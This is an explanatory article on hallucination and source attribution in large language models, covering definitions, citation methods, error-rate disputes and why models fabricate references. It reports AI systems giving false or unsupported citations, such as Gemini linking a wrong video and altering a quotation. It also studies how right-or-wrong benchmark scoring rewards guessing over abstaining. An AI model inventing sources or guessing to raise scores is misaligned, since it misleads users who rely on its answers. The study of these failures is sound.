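# Source attribution and hallucination in large language models

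## What are hallucination and source attribution?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write reports. The models write fluently whether or not the content is right. Researchers use the word *hallucination* for fluent output that is false or unsupported. *Source attribution* means linking a claim to the document that supports it or that the model drew it from, usually through a citation such as a footnote, a web address or the name of a court case.

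One answer from Google's assistant Gemini had both problems. In June 2025 the French broadcaster Radio France asked Gemini "Did Elon Musk do a Nazi salute?" and told it to use Radio France's material where possible. Gemini replied that Musk had allegedly given one. It cited a Radio France segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts", quoted a few words from it and attached a link. Radio France's evaluator examined the answer for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study in which 22 public broadcasters graded AI answers about the news. The link opened a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer. The Radio France segment exists, but it is satire, and Gemini presented it as fact. Gemini also added words to a line it quoted.

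The altered quotation is a small hallucination, and so is the statement that the link leads to the segment. The link itself is an *unsupported citation* because the video is real but nothing in it states or implies the claim. If the video did not exist, the link would be a *fabricated source*. We can't tell from either fault what Musk did, which is one reason to judge the quality of a citation separately from the truth of the claim.

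### Memory and supplied documents

A language model predicts each *token*, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*. It generates an author's name or a year in a citation the same way it generates the rest of the sentence.

Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can recall from those weights without being given a document. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, notes that the only precise way to map this knowledge is to question the model and check its answers by hand.

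The alternative is to place documents in the model's input along with the question. A user can paste them in, or a search system can fetch them, which engineers call *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The model still predicts the next token, but now it predicts from the documents as well as the question. It also still uses its weights, so an answer can contain things that are in none of the documents. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model answered Eihei-ji, although the paragraphs did not include that detail.

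### Errors about the world and errors about the document

A *factual* error contradicts facts about the world. In an example from the same survey, a model names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, but his mother was Dulce of Barcelona. A *faithfulness* error contradicts the supplied document or adds to it. One mistake can be both. In a hypothetical example from Brunello, a passage gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 feet), and an answer gives it as 1,083 metres. An answer can also be correct but unfaithful, as *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) points out, if the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998.

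"Hallucination" first referred to a lack of faithfulness to a source text. Researchers in machine translation used the word for fluent translations that had little to do with the original sentence, and it then spread to summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) divided hallucinations into two kinds. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material that is in the document, while an *extrinsic* one adds information that a reader could not infer from it. One of their test articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another system dated the election to 2016, a year that the article did not mention. The date is an extrinsic hallucination even though it is correct, and the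 human-written summary also added it.

Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark up each summary of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations in this sense. Most of these were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. The summarisers date from 2020 or earlier and are far weaker than current models, so the rates are out of date, but the labels are still used.

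The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are still used, but with a change of meaning, because a chat assistant often has no document to be faithful to. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps "intrinsic" for conflicts with the input and redefines "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's *training data*. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might still say in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. This answer is a factual error because it is out of date, but it is not a hallucination under the paper's definition because it agrees with the training data. A model does hallucinate if it describes the collection of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

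They draw the line there because the remedies differ. *Abstention*, or declining to answer for lack of knowledge, will stop a model from inventing bookshops, but it will not improve the model's knowledge of the Olympics. This reasoning seems right, but the definition is hard to apply because developers often keep training data secret. Bang and colleagues had to assume that the data included Wikipedia, and they tested how a model responds when it lacks knowledge by asking about things that do not exist.

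Surveys have not settled on either usage. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, classify the answer "Charles Dickens" to the question of who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the reference answer, which is neither a user's document nor the training data. A rate of "extrinsic hallucination" therefore means little unless the definition is given. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) deals with this problem by testing on both kinds of benchmark. One marks hallucinations word by word in answers based on retrieved documents, and the other consists of the three HalluLens tasks on extrinsic hallucination.

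Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, would prefer every study to state its assumptions: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Suppose a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and a user asks where Holmes lives. If the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address, the reply is a hallucination if the passage takes precedence, but correct if real-world facts do.

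Their formal definition breaks an answer *y* into a set *C*(*y*) of *atomic claims*, which are single checkable statements. Given the input *x* and the declared assumptions, a function *T*(*x*, *c*) marks each claim *c* as true, false or unknown. The answer is a hallucination if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim in *C*(*y*). Splitting the answer matters because a single verdict on a whole sentence would not show which part is false. In the invented business summary "TechCorp exceeded analyst expectations with Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion," the revenue figure matches the source article, but the claim about expectations is false because analysts had expected $2.3 billion.

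Definitions differ on whether claims marked "unknown" are hallucinations. Liu and colleagues count only false claims. Zhang and colleagues also count claims that established knowledge cannot verify, and they concede that this includes harmless output such as an idea for a research paper. Alansari and Luqman also use the wider definition, which covers output that is inaccurate "or unsupported by external evidence". The wider definition is more useful for citations, because a source's failure to support a claim usually does not show whether the claim is true.

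### A test for support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test that ordinary readers can use to judge whether a source supports a claim. A system produces a statement *s* and points to a passage *P*. The statement is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer, reading *s* as of a particular time, would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence.

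One example concerns the Beatles guitarist George Harrison. A passage gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. The statement to be checked is that he was 25 when the album came out. The passage does not contain that age, but a reader can work it out from the dates, so the passage supports the statement. This relation is called *entailment*, which means that a reader of the passage would conclude that the statement is true.

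Nobody can test a sentence from a conversation, such as "he was 25 years old", without knowing who "he" is and which moment the speaker means. The full definition therefore requires the sentence to have a clear meaning in its context, and the test applies to a paraphrase that stands on its own ("George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released"). A sentence too garbled to paraphrase fails, and the definition does not cover questions.

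Rashkin and colleagues also had annotators use the test. Annotators first judged whether they understood the output without seeing the source, so that the source could not help them fill gaps. Then they judged whether *all* of the output's information followed from the source. An output failed if its wording was misleading or if even one detail was slightly changed. Some cases still depend on what the reader knows. Three running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes entail that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only for someone who knows that those three films make up the trilogy. Partly for this reason, five people judged each example. Any automatic check of citations has to imitate such judgments.

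The test does not measure whether a statement is true, because Rashkin and colleagues left the quality of the source to separate measures. A statement that accurately repeats an error in *P* is therefore fully attributable to *P*. Gemini's answer about Musk fails the test because nobody who had watched the *Telegraph* video would say that, "according to" it, Radio France had broadcast those words. If the answer had included a working link to the satirical segment, it would have come much closer to passing but would still have misled its reader.

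For answers with many claims, *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds that every claim, apart from matters of opinion, should have a reference, and that every reference should directly support the claim it accompanies.

### Support and origin

So far, "attribution" has meant *support*. In machine learning it can also mean *origin*, the text that caused the model to write what it wrote. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, trace the confusion between the two meanings to two research communities that adopted the word separately. Researchers on language processing look for a source that backs up an output, which Worledge and colleagues call *corroborative* attribution. Researchers who try to explain model behaviour look for the training examples that most influenced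 the output, which they call *contributive* attribution. A corroborating source need not have been in the training data. A lawyer with a machine-drafted document may want both kinds of attribution, to confirm that the draft follows local law and to learn which existing documents it borrows from.

The texts that state a fact are not always the ones that most influence a model to produce it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on models they had trained on 160 billion tokens of web text, the largest with 8 billion parameters (weights). They took 5,415 facts of the type "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA" and ranked candidate texts in two ways. BM25, a classical keyword search, was better at finding passages that state the fact. Their own method, TrackStar, estimates influence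 from how each text would shift the model's weights. When they trained the finished model for one more step on a text TrackStar had found, the probability of the right answer rose more than it did with BM25's texts. Many influential texts did state the fact, but others only reinforced general expectations, such as which names are common or what kind of answer a question calls for.

The gap narrowed as models grew and saw more training text. Current models are much larger than 8 billion parameters, so the gap may be smaller in them, but these experiments don't establish that. One extra training step is also only a proxy for the real test, which is to retrain the model without the text and see what changes. Chang and colleagues judged retraining impractical at this scale.

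Another way to look for an output's origins, which takes less computation, is to search the training data for the model's exact words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* to do this for the openly published OLMo models. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in under five seconds for a typical answer. If a model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the user sees training documents with the same phrase. They caution that a match does not prove that the document caused the output, and that users should not treat it as evidence that the output is true. The same words can occur in an unreliable page or in a context that changes their meaning.

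When the input includes documents, the question of origin becomes whether the model used the passage it cites or would have given the same answer without it. A citation has *citation support* if the source entails the claim. It has *citation faithfulness* if the source also influenced the answer.

### Three ways of producing a citation

How much a citation can show depends on how the system made it. Li and colleagues distinguish three procedures.

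The simplest form of source attribution is citation from memory. The model writes both the answer and the reference from its parametric knowledge, without looking anything up. The reference may be right, but like any other part of the answer, it can also be invented.

In *post-retrieval* answering, the system first searches for documents and puts them into the input, and the model then writes its answer. This is RAG with citations added. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) note in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* that a standard RAG system does not by itself point to the documents behind an answer. Because the documents come from a search, they normally exist. The remaining risk is that the model cites a document for a claim that the document does not support, perhaps a claim that came from the model's weights.

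In *post-generation* attribution, the model first writes an answer, and the system then uses both the question and the answer to search for supporting documents. Some systems also revise whatever they cannot support. A citation found this way may be excellent evidence for the claim, but it cannot show where the claim came from, because the system found the document after the model had written the sentence.

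Schreieder and colleagues reviewed 134 papers and added two variants. In one, the user supplies the documents, so there is no search. In the other, the model starts a search for evidence partway through writing. Of the 126 approaches that use outside documents, 58% search before writing, 20% rely on documents from the user, 18% search afterwards and 4% search while writing. Only 25 approaches rely on what the model learned in training, and most of those only test existing models. The literature search took place in February 2025, so these figures largely predate the spread of *deep research agents*, which search and read in many steps and then write a long report with citations.

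## When is a failure of attribution also a hallucination?

A claim can be true even if its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, and it can be false even if the source does support it. Two people can therefore count different numbers of hallucinations in the same text if one judges by whether the claims are true and the other by whether the sources support them.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested AI legal research tools and illustrated their grading with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer that says it does and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 Supreme Court decision that recognised the right, is true and supported. If the answer cites *Miranda v. Arizona* instead, the claim is still true, but the case is about police questioning and doesn't support it. If the answer cites a made-up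 case such as "Pellworth v. Ohio", the claim is true but the source is fabricated.

A false claim can have a citation that supports it. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place and put himself at the top of the results. A day later, he searched Google for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. Google ranked him first and mentioned his victory, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 *New York Times* article reprinted in the *Miami Herald*. Germain's post supports that answer, but the post itself is false.

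The article also describes a false claim with an unsupported citation. A Google AI Overview (a machine-written summary shown above search results) was asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It said there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's website, which lists him. The last combination is a false claim with a fabricated source, such as "There is no right to same-sex marriage in the United States" with a citation to the invented case *Pellworth v. Ohio*.

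It isn't always obvious whether a source is fabricated or is real but doesn't support the claim. For example, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw research tool cited a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure for a point about deadlines. The Rules are real, but they contain no such paragraph. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) want every benchmark to state how strict its existence check is, because a document can exist without containing the cited provision or quotation.

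### One answer with several error rates

Suppose a model writes an answer with ten claims and gives one citation for each. In this invented example, the claims divide as follows:

| | Claim is true | Claim is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source exists and supports the claim | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Source exists but does not support the claim | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Source does not exist | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

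The *factual error rate* is the share of claims that are false, which is 3 out of 10, or 30%. The *unsupported rate* is the share of claims whose citations do not support them. It includes claims with fabricated sources, since a document that does not exist cannot support anything. The unsupported rate is therefore (3 + 2) out of 10, or 50%. The *fabricated-source rate* is 2 out of 10, or 20%.

Three claims are false and five are unsupported by their citations, but two are both, so 3 + 5 − 2 = 6 claims have at least one fault. A fact-checker who ignored the citations would pass the three true claims that have bad ones. Someone who checked only the citations would pass the one false claim that its source supports. A system that deleted every unsupported claim would remove three true claims and keep that false one.

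Google's AI Overviews show a similar gap between whether an answer is right and whether its sources support it. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test by Oumi, which makes software for checking AI output. Oumi searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Of 1,609 overviews from early 2026, 9% gave a wrong answer, 39% gave the right answer with every claim supported, and 52% gave the right answer but included at least one claim that the cited pages did not support.

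One AI model judged only whether the overview answered the question correctly, and another judged whether each claim was supported. An overview with a correct and well-sourced date could therefore be counted in the 52% because another claim in it was unsupported. Of the 4,876 individual claims, 33% lacked support. Even in the overviews that gave a wrong answer, about half the claims were supported. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Errors in the answer key could change the 9% but not the 33%, which did not depend on the key.

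### The dispute over misattribution

The argument for counting every bad citation as a hallucination starts from the fact that a citation is also a statement. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) calls a citation "a formal assertion of a relationship between works" in its statement on rejecting papers with hallucinated references. A sentence that cites *Miranda* for the right to same-sex marriage correctly asserts that the right exists but falsely asserts that *Miranda* supports it.

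Following this reasoning, Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that does not support it. A correct answer with no citation is only "incomplete", because it makes no false statement about a source. Oddly, deleting the *Miranda* citation would therefore turn a hallucination into an incomplete answer, even though the reader would learn nothing more about the law.

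They also argue from the way lawyers rely on citations. LexisNexis had promised linked legal citations that were "hallucination-free", and its tool did link to real documents. But if linking to real documents were enough, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would never hallucinate, which they call "a plainly irrational result". They consider misused cases potentially more dangerous than invented ones because the misuse is harder to spot. A lawyer can discover that a case is invented by looking it up, but has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

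In an example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, a user has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A model could answer yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which sets a 30-day limit. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who trusted the answer might give up on day 31 with a month left. The citation would pass checks that the source exists and is on the right topic. It might even pass a check of the sentence "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives 30 days", because the rule entails that narrower statement.

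Taranukhin and Shwartz would count this as a legal hallucination, but they don't want a single rate for all such failures. They list eight kinds, including invented authorities, real authorities that don't support the claim, law from the wrong jurisdiction and outdated law.

The case against counting a failure of attribution as a hallucination is that a true claim with a poor footnote needs a new footnote, while a false claim needs to be corrected or removed. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) illustrates this with a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One of the supplied documents identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If a model answers "1960", that is a *response failure*, and no choice of citations can repair it because none of the documents supports that date. If the model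 answers "28 March 2004" but does not cite the document about the capital, that is a *citation failure*. The model only has to add the missing citation, because the answer is right and the evidence is available.

Buchmann and Gurevych found that combining these failures in one score changes the results. They tested models on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from two to four documents, and measured the share of necessary documents each model cited. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 62.5% across all questions but 76.1% on those it answered correctly. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the figures were 80.2% and 87.0%. Part of the gap may arise because questions that are easy to answer may also be easy to cite for. Still, a low score across all questions does not show whether a model needs to improve at citing or at answering.

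The board of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, also said that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, after the company GPTZero reported hallucinated references in the conference's papers (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The board suggested that an author might have given a model a partial description of a source and asked it to format the reference. *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a sarcastically titled blog post, takes the statement as a sign that the conference's leaders were unsure what to do about such papers. The board's explanation is plausible for some references, but a reader who cannot find the cited paper cannot tell whether the reference was based on a real one.

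The argument that a citation is an assertion seems right. A reference to a paper that does not exist is a false statement, whether or not the claim it accompanies is true. The citation is then a hallucination, but that does not make the claim one. If we count claims and citations separately, the ten-claim answer contains 20 assertions, ten about the world and ten about sources. Three of the claims and five of the citations are false, for a combined rate of 40%. That figure doesn't show whether the claims or the citations need fixing, so it is more useful to report the two rates, 30% and 50%, separately.

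### Why published rates differ

Papers that report hallucinations have settled this dispute differently. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking scholarly references, checks only whether a reference matches a real record. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) defines hallucinations as fluent but factually incorrect output, and treats the question of where an answer came from separately. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as hallucinated if either its reference or its content fails a check against the source. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the widest definition of the four, which includes answers that do not fit the user's question.

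The table applies these definitions to the ten-claim answer, assuming that every claim is relevant to the question and that the model retrieved only the real documents it cites.

| Work | What counts as a hallucination | Rate for the ten-claim answer |
|---|---|---|
| *CiteAudit* | A reference with no matching scholarly record | 20% of references |
| Brink and colleagues | Factually incorrect output | 30% of claims |
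| Fan and colleagues | A claim whose reference or content fails the check | 50% of claims |
| Zhao and colleagues | Output that is incorrect, unsupported or off the question | 60% of claims |
| Magesh and colleagues | A whole answer that is incorrect or misgrounded | 100% (one answer out of one) |

A paper's definition can also be wider than its measurement. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) defines "attribution hallucination" to include citations of misrepresented publications as well as non-existent ones. Its automatic check looks up the reference's title or DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, and accepts close title matches. A real paper cited for something it does not contain would therefore pass. A reference with the right title and the wrong authors could also pass, but it would count as a hallucination under *CiteAudit*'s definition, which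 requires all the essential details to match. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for legal citations, also counts a correct case with the wrong page number as a hallucination.

Category names can also mislead. In *HAD* (2025), "fictional attribution" means invented information about real people or things, such as a made-up quotation, though it sounds like a bad citation. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) classes invented references as "extrinsic" hallucinations under Bang and colleagues' HalluLens scheme, but it swaps the scheme's two definitions. It treats the references as extrinsic because they depart from the input, whereas under the original definition they are extrinsic because they are inconsistent with the training data.

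In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition of hallucination can matter by applying two criteria to the same 900 answers, which three small open models wrote in response to 300 questions. Let *R* be the short reference answer that comes with a question. Under the support criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim *c* that *R* does not entail (*R* ⊭ *c*). Under the factual criterion, it is a hallucination only if *R* contradicts one of its claims (*R* ⊨ ¬*c*) or if a specific detail, such as a name or date, is untrue.

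The criteria give different results when a correct answer includes a true detail missing from the reference. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference is "Canberra". The answer "Canberra, where Parliament moved in 1927" is a hallucination under the support criterion but not under the factual one.

Valjakka and colleagues had AI models judge the answers under each criterion. GPT-5.4 labelled 99% of the answers from one of the models, Mistral-7B, as hallucinations with a prompt about support, and 59% with a prompt about factual correctness. A human annotator who applied the factual criterion labelled 51%. The rates from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 differed much less between the two prompts, at 54% and 52%, so the effect also depends on how a judge interprets its instructions. These tests used reference answers, not citations.

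Rates also depend on whether researchers count failed citations or answers that contain them. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of models that search the web, reports that 13.1% of one Claude Sonnet model's citations failed the study's fidelity test, and that 62.9% of the model's answers contained at least one failure. The answers averaged 12.7 citations each. If every answer had that many citations and failures were independent, 1 − (1 − 0.131)^12.7, or about 83%, of answers would contain a failure. The lower observed figure suggests that failures cluster in certain answers, although variation in the number of citations could also explain some of the difference.

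Figures from a single experiment can conflict if the denominator changes. The Miami Herald article reports that 56% of the *correct* overviews from Google's Gemini 3 were not fully supported. In Webb's comparison of Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 on 158 questions, 56% is the share of *all* Gemini 3 overviews that were correct but not fully supported. Since 94% of those overviews were correct, the share among correct ones is 56/94, or about 60%.

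## Why do language models invent sources?

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, completed a doctoral dissertation called "Probabilistic and On-Line Methods in Machine Learning" at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the dissertation's title. None of them searched the web, and each gave a different wrong title. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and named the right university, but gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles suit a computer scientist in Kalai's field.

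### Writing a reference from memory

During training, every document adjusts the same set of weights to make the model more likely to predict that document's words. The weights retain patterns that many documents share and particular strings that recur often enough to be memorized, but training does not record which document a fact came from. If a page's title appears in the text, the model learns it as more text to predict, not as a label on the facts below it. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as "often oblivious" to where their knowledge came from and attributes their unreliable citations to ordinary training.

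When a user asks for a reference, a model can easily reproduce the format (surnames and initials, year, title, journal, volume and page numbers) because its training text is full of bibliographies. The details are harder to get right because many of them are arbitrary. Nobody can work out from a paper's subject that it starts on page 345. If the paper appears in thousands of reference lists, the right digits are also the most probable ones. If it appears in only one or two, the most probable tokens may be whatever usually fills that position, such as a surname common in the field or the name of a leading journal. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the later details fit the earlier ones even when all of them are wrong.

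An invented reference can combine details from real publications. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that groups customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One of the references in the reply, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", supposedly from 2010, does not exist. Niimi traced some of the authors' names, the opening of the title and the journal to different real publications. The numbers and the rest of the title were made up.

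*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* explains such errors in general as cases where frequent but non-factual associations outweigh the faithful ones. To find the cause of a hallucination, it varies the input at random and checks which parts make the false output more likely. In a blended reference, the association between a topic and its best-known journal could outweigh the much rarer association between one paper and the journal that published it.

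### Facts that training text mentions once

Language models repeat some of the errors in their training text. But Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make things up even if that text had no errors. Their proof applies to *base models*, which have completed only the first and largest stage of training and have not yet been turned into assistants.

They start by linking the generation of statements to the easier task of classifying them. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid (*V*) and the rest errors (*E*). Build a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities can serve as the classifier: label a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and "error" otherwise. Let err_test be the share of test items that this rule mislabels, and let err be the probability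 that the model generates an error. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_test − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the errors misclassified as valid. Each has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it adds more than 1/|*E*| to err. It adds only half of 1/|*E*| to err_test, because errors make up half of the test. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For example, a birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

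The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training distribution. Training tends to keep δ small because it would push all those probabilities up or down together if doing so would improve the model's predictions.

The inequality means that a model will generate false statements if its probabilities do not separate them from true ones. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't use other people's birthdays to work out one that never appeared in its training text.

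Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts never appeared in the training text. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The number of facts seen once indicates how many others the text left out, but the facts seen once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

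The exact bound subtracts a few corrections from this *singleton rate*, sr. For *N* training examples, and with |*E*| now counting the wrong answers to a single question, it holds with at least 99% probability that

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%.

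The theorem assumes that each right answer is random and unrelated to the others, which is nearly true of page numbers and DOIs. Titles and authors fit this assumption poorly because a paper's subject narrows down both, so a guess is more likely to be right and looks more convincing when it is wrong. The 20% is an illustration, not a measured rate for birthdays or references.

An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, did not include prompts or the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to that work, points out that it also had no notion of truth. A "fact" was anything that the source of the training documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia. An accurate reference to an obscure paper could therefore count as a hallucination. The 2025 version instead distinguishes valid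 statements from errors.

Neither version shows that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. But it would imitate its training text poorly, so its δ would be large.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives this stage because of how the field grades models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing is the better policy even when *p* is 1 in 365.

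Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower under its scoring guide than a fair answer with some hallucinations.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in a benchmark's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If a guess has probability *p* of being correct, its average score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. The paper recommends adding this rule to established benchmarks rather than creating more hallucination tests, because models could still score higher by guessing on the established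 benchmarks if their scoring stayed the same.

The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmark scoring. Finding out would require training the same model under both scoring rules. The incentive probably applies to references too. A grader that looks only at the answer does not penalise an invented reference, and a grader that rewards citations without opening them would reward it. Search does not remove the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

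Allowing a model to abstain does not by itself stop it from inventing sources. In the main experiment, Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave any field blank if it was unsure. Of the 100 references it produced, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper.

### Which parts of a reference fail

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured errors in each part of a reference separately. They had nine open models write roughly 108,000 references on 50 computer-science topics, without search, in lists of 5, 10 or 15. They checked each reference against OpenAlex, a public index of research, and had a model with web search re-examine doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with the final labels in 93% of a sample of 200.

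The table shows the percentage of correct entries for two of the models.

| Model and list length | Authors | Title | Year | Venue | DOI | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 5 references | 16.0 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 39.8 | 54.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 15 references | 13.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B, 5 references | 15.4 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 5.0 |
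| Mistral Small 24B, 15 references | 8.2 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 1.9 |

Every model was least accurate on author names, at every list length. Citation style made no significant difference across the eight styles tested, such as APA and Chicago. Models retrained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the originals. In lists of 15 references, for example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 2.9% entirely right, and its retrained version got 0.4%. All nine models are small by current standards, so the ranking of the fields by accuracy is more informative than the rates.

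Niimi's results help explain why models have trouble with authors. In the 68 partly wrong references, GPT-4.1 tended to get the title and first author right even for moderately cited papers, but co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had roughly 1,000 citations. We would expect this if repetition drives recall, because people often mention a paper by its title and first author but seldom list the co-authors outside a bibliography. Chen and colleagues gave the author list a single label, so wrong co-authors could make the whole list count as wrong.

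The high DOI score for Qwen2.5-32B is surprising, since DOIs are largely arbitrary. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model memorised an unusual number of them. The checking procedure may also have raised the score. It looks up the DOI first, so a DOI that belongs to another paper could match a record even if the title and authors don't match.

Among references to real papers, Niimi found a strong correlation (*r* = 0.75) between the logarithm of a paper's citation count and the similarity of the generated reference to the true one. Niimi puts the start of reliable recall at about 90 citations and near-perfect recall at 1,248. But GPT-4.1 got the year, journal, volume and pages wrong for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, even though it had 12,218 citations. It also gave a paper on generative adversarial networks with 19,612 citations the title "Generative Adversarial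 Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which mixes in wording from survey articles. A famous paper whose title resembles several others may be easier to confuse than a less famous one with a distinctive title.

GPT-4.1's accuracy on publication years was almost uncorrelated with citation count (*r* = 0.04). Niimi explains this by saying that the model estimates when a topic was most active instead of recalling the paper's date. But Niimi asked the model for "recent" papers, using a template with 2023 as the sample year. All four faulty references that Niimi prints as examples are dated 2023, although the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022. The prompt may therefore explain much of this result.

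### Later references and the neurons behind errors

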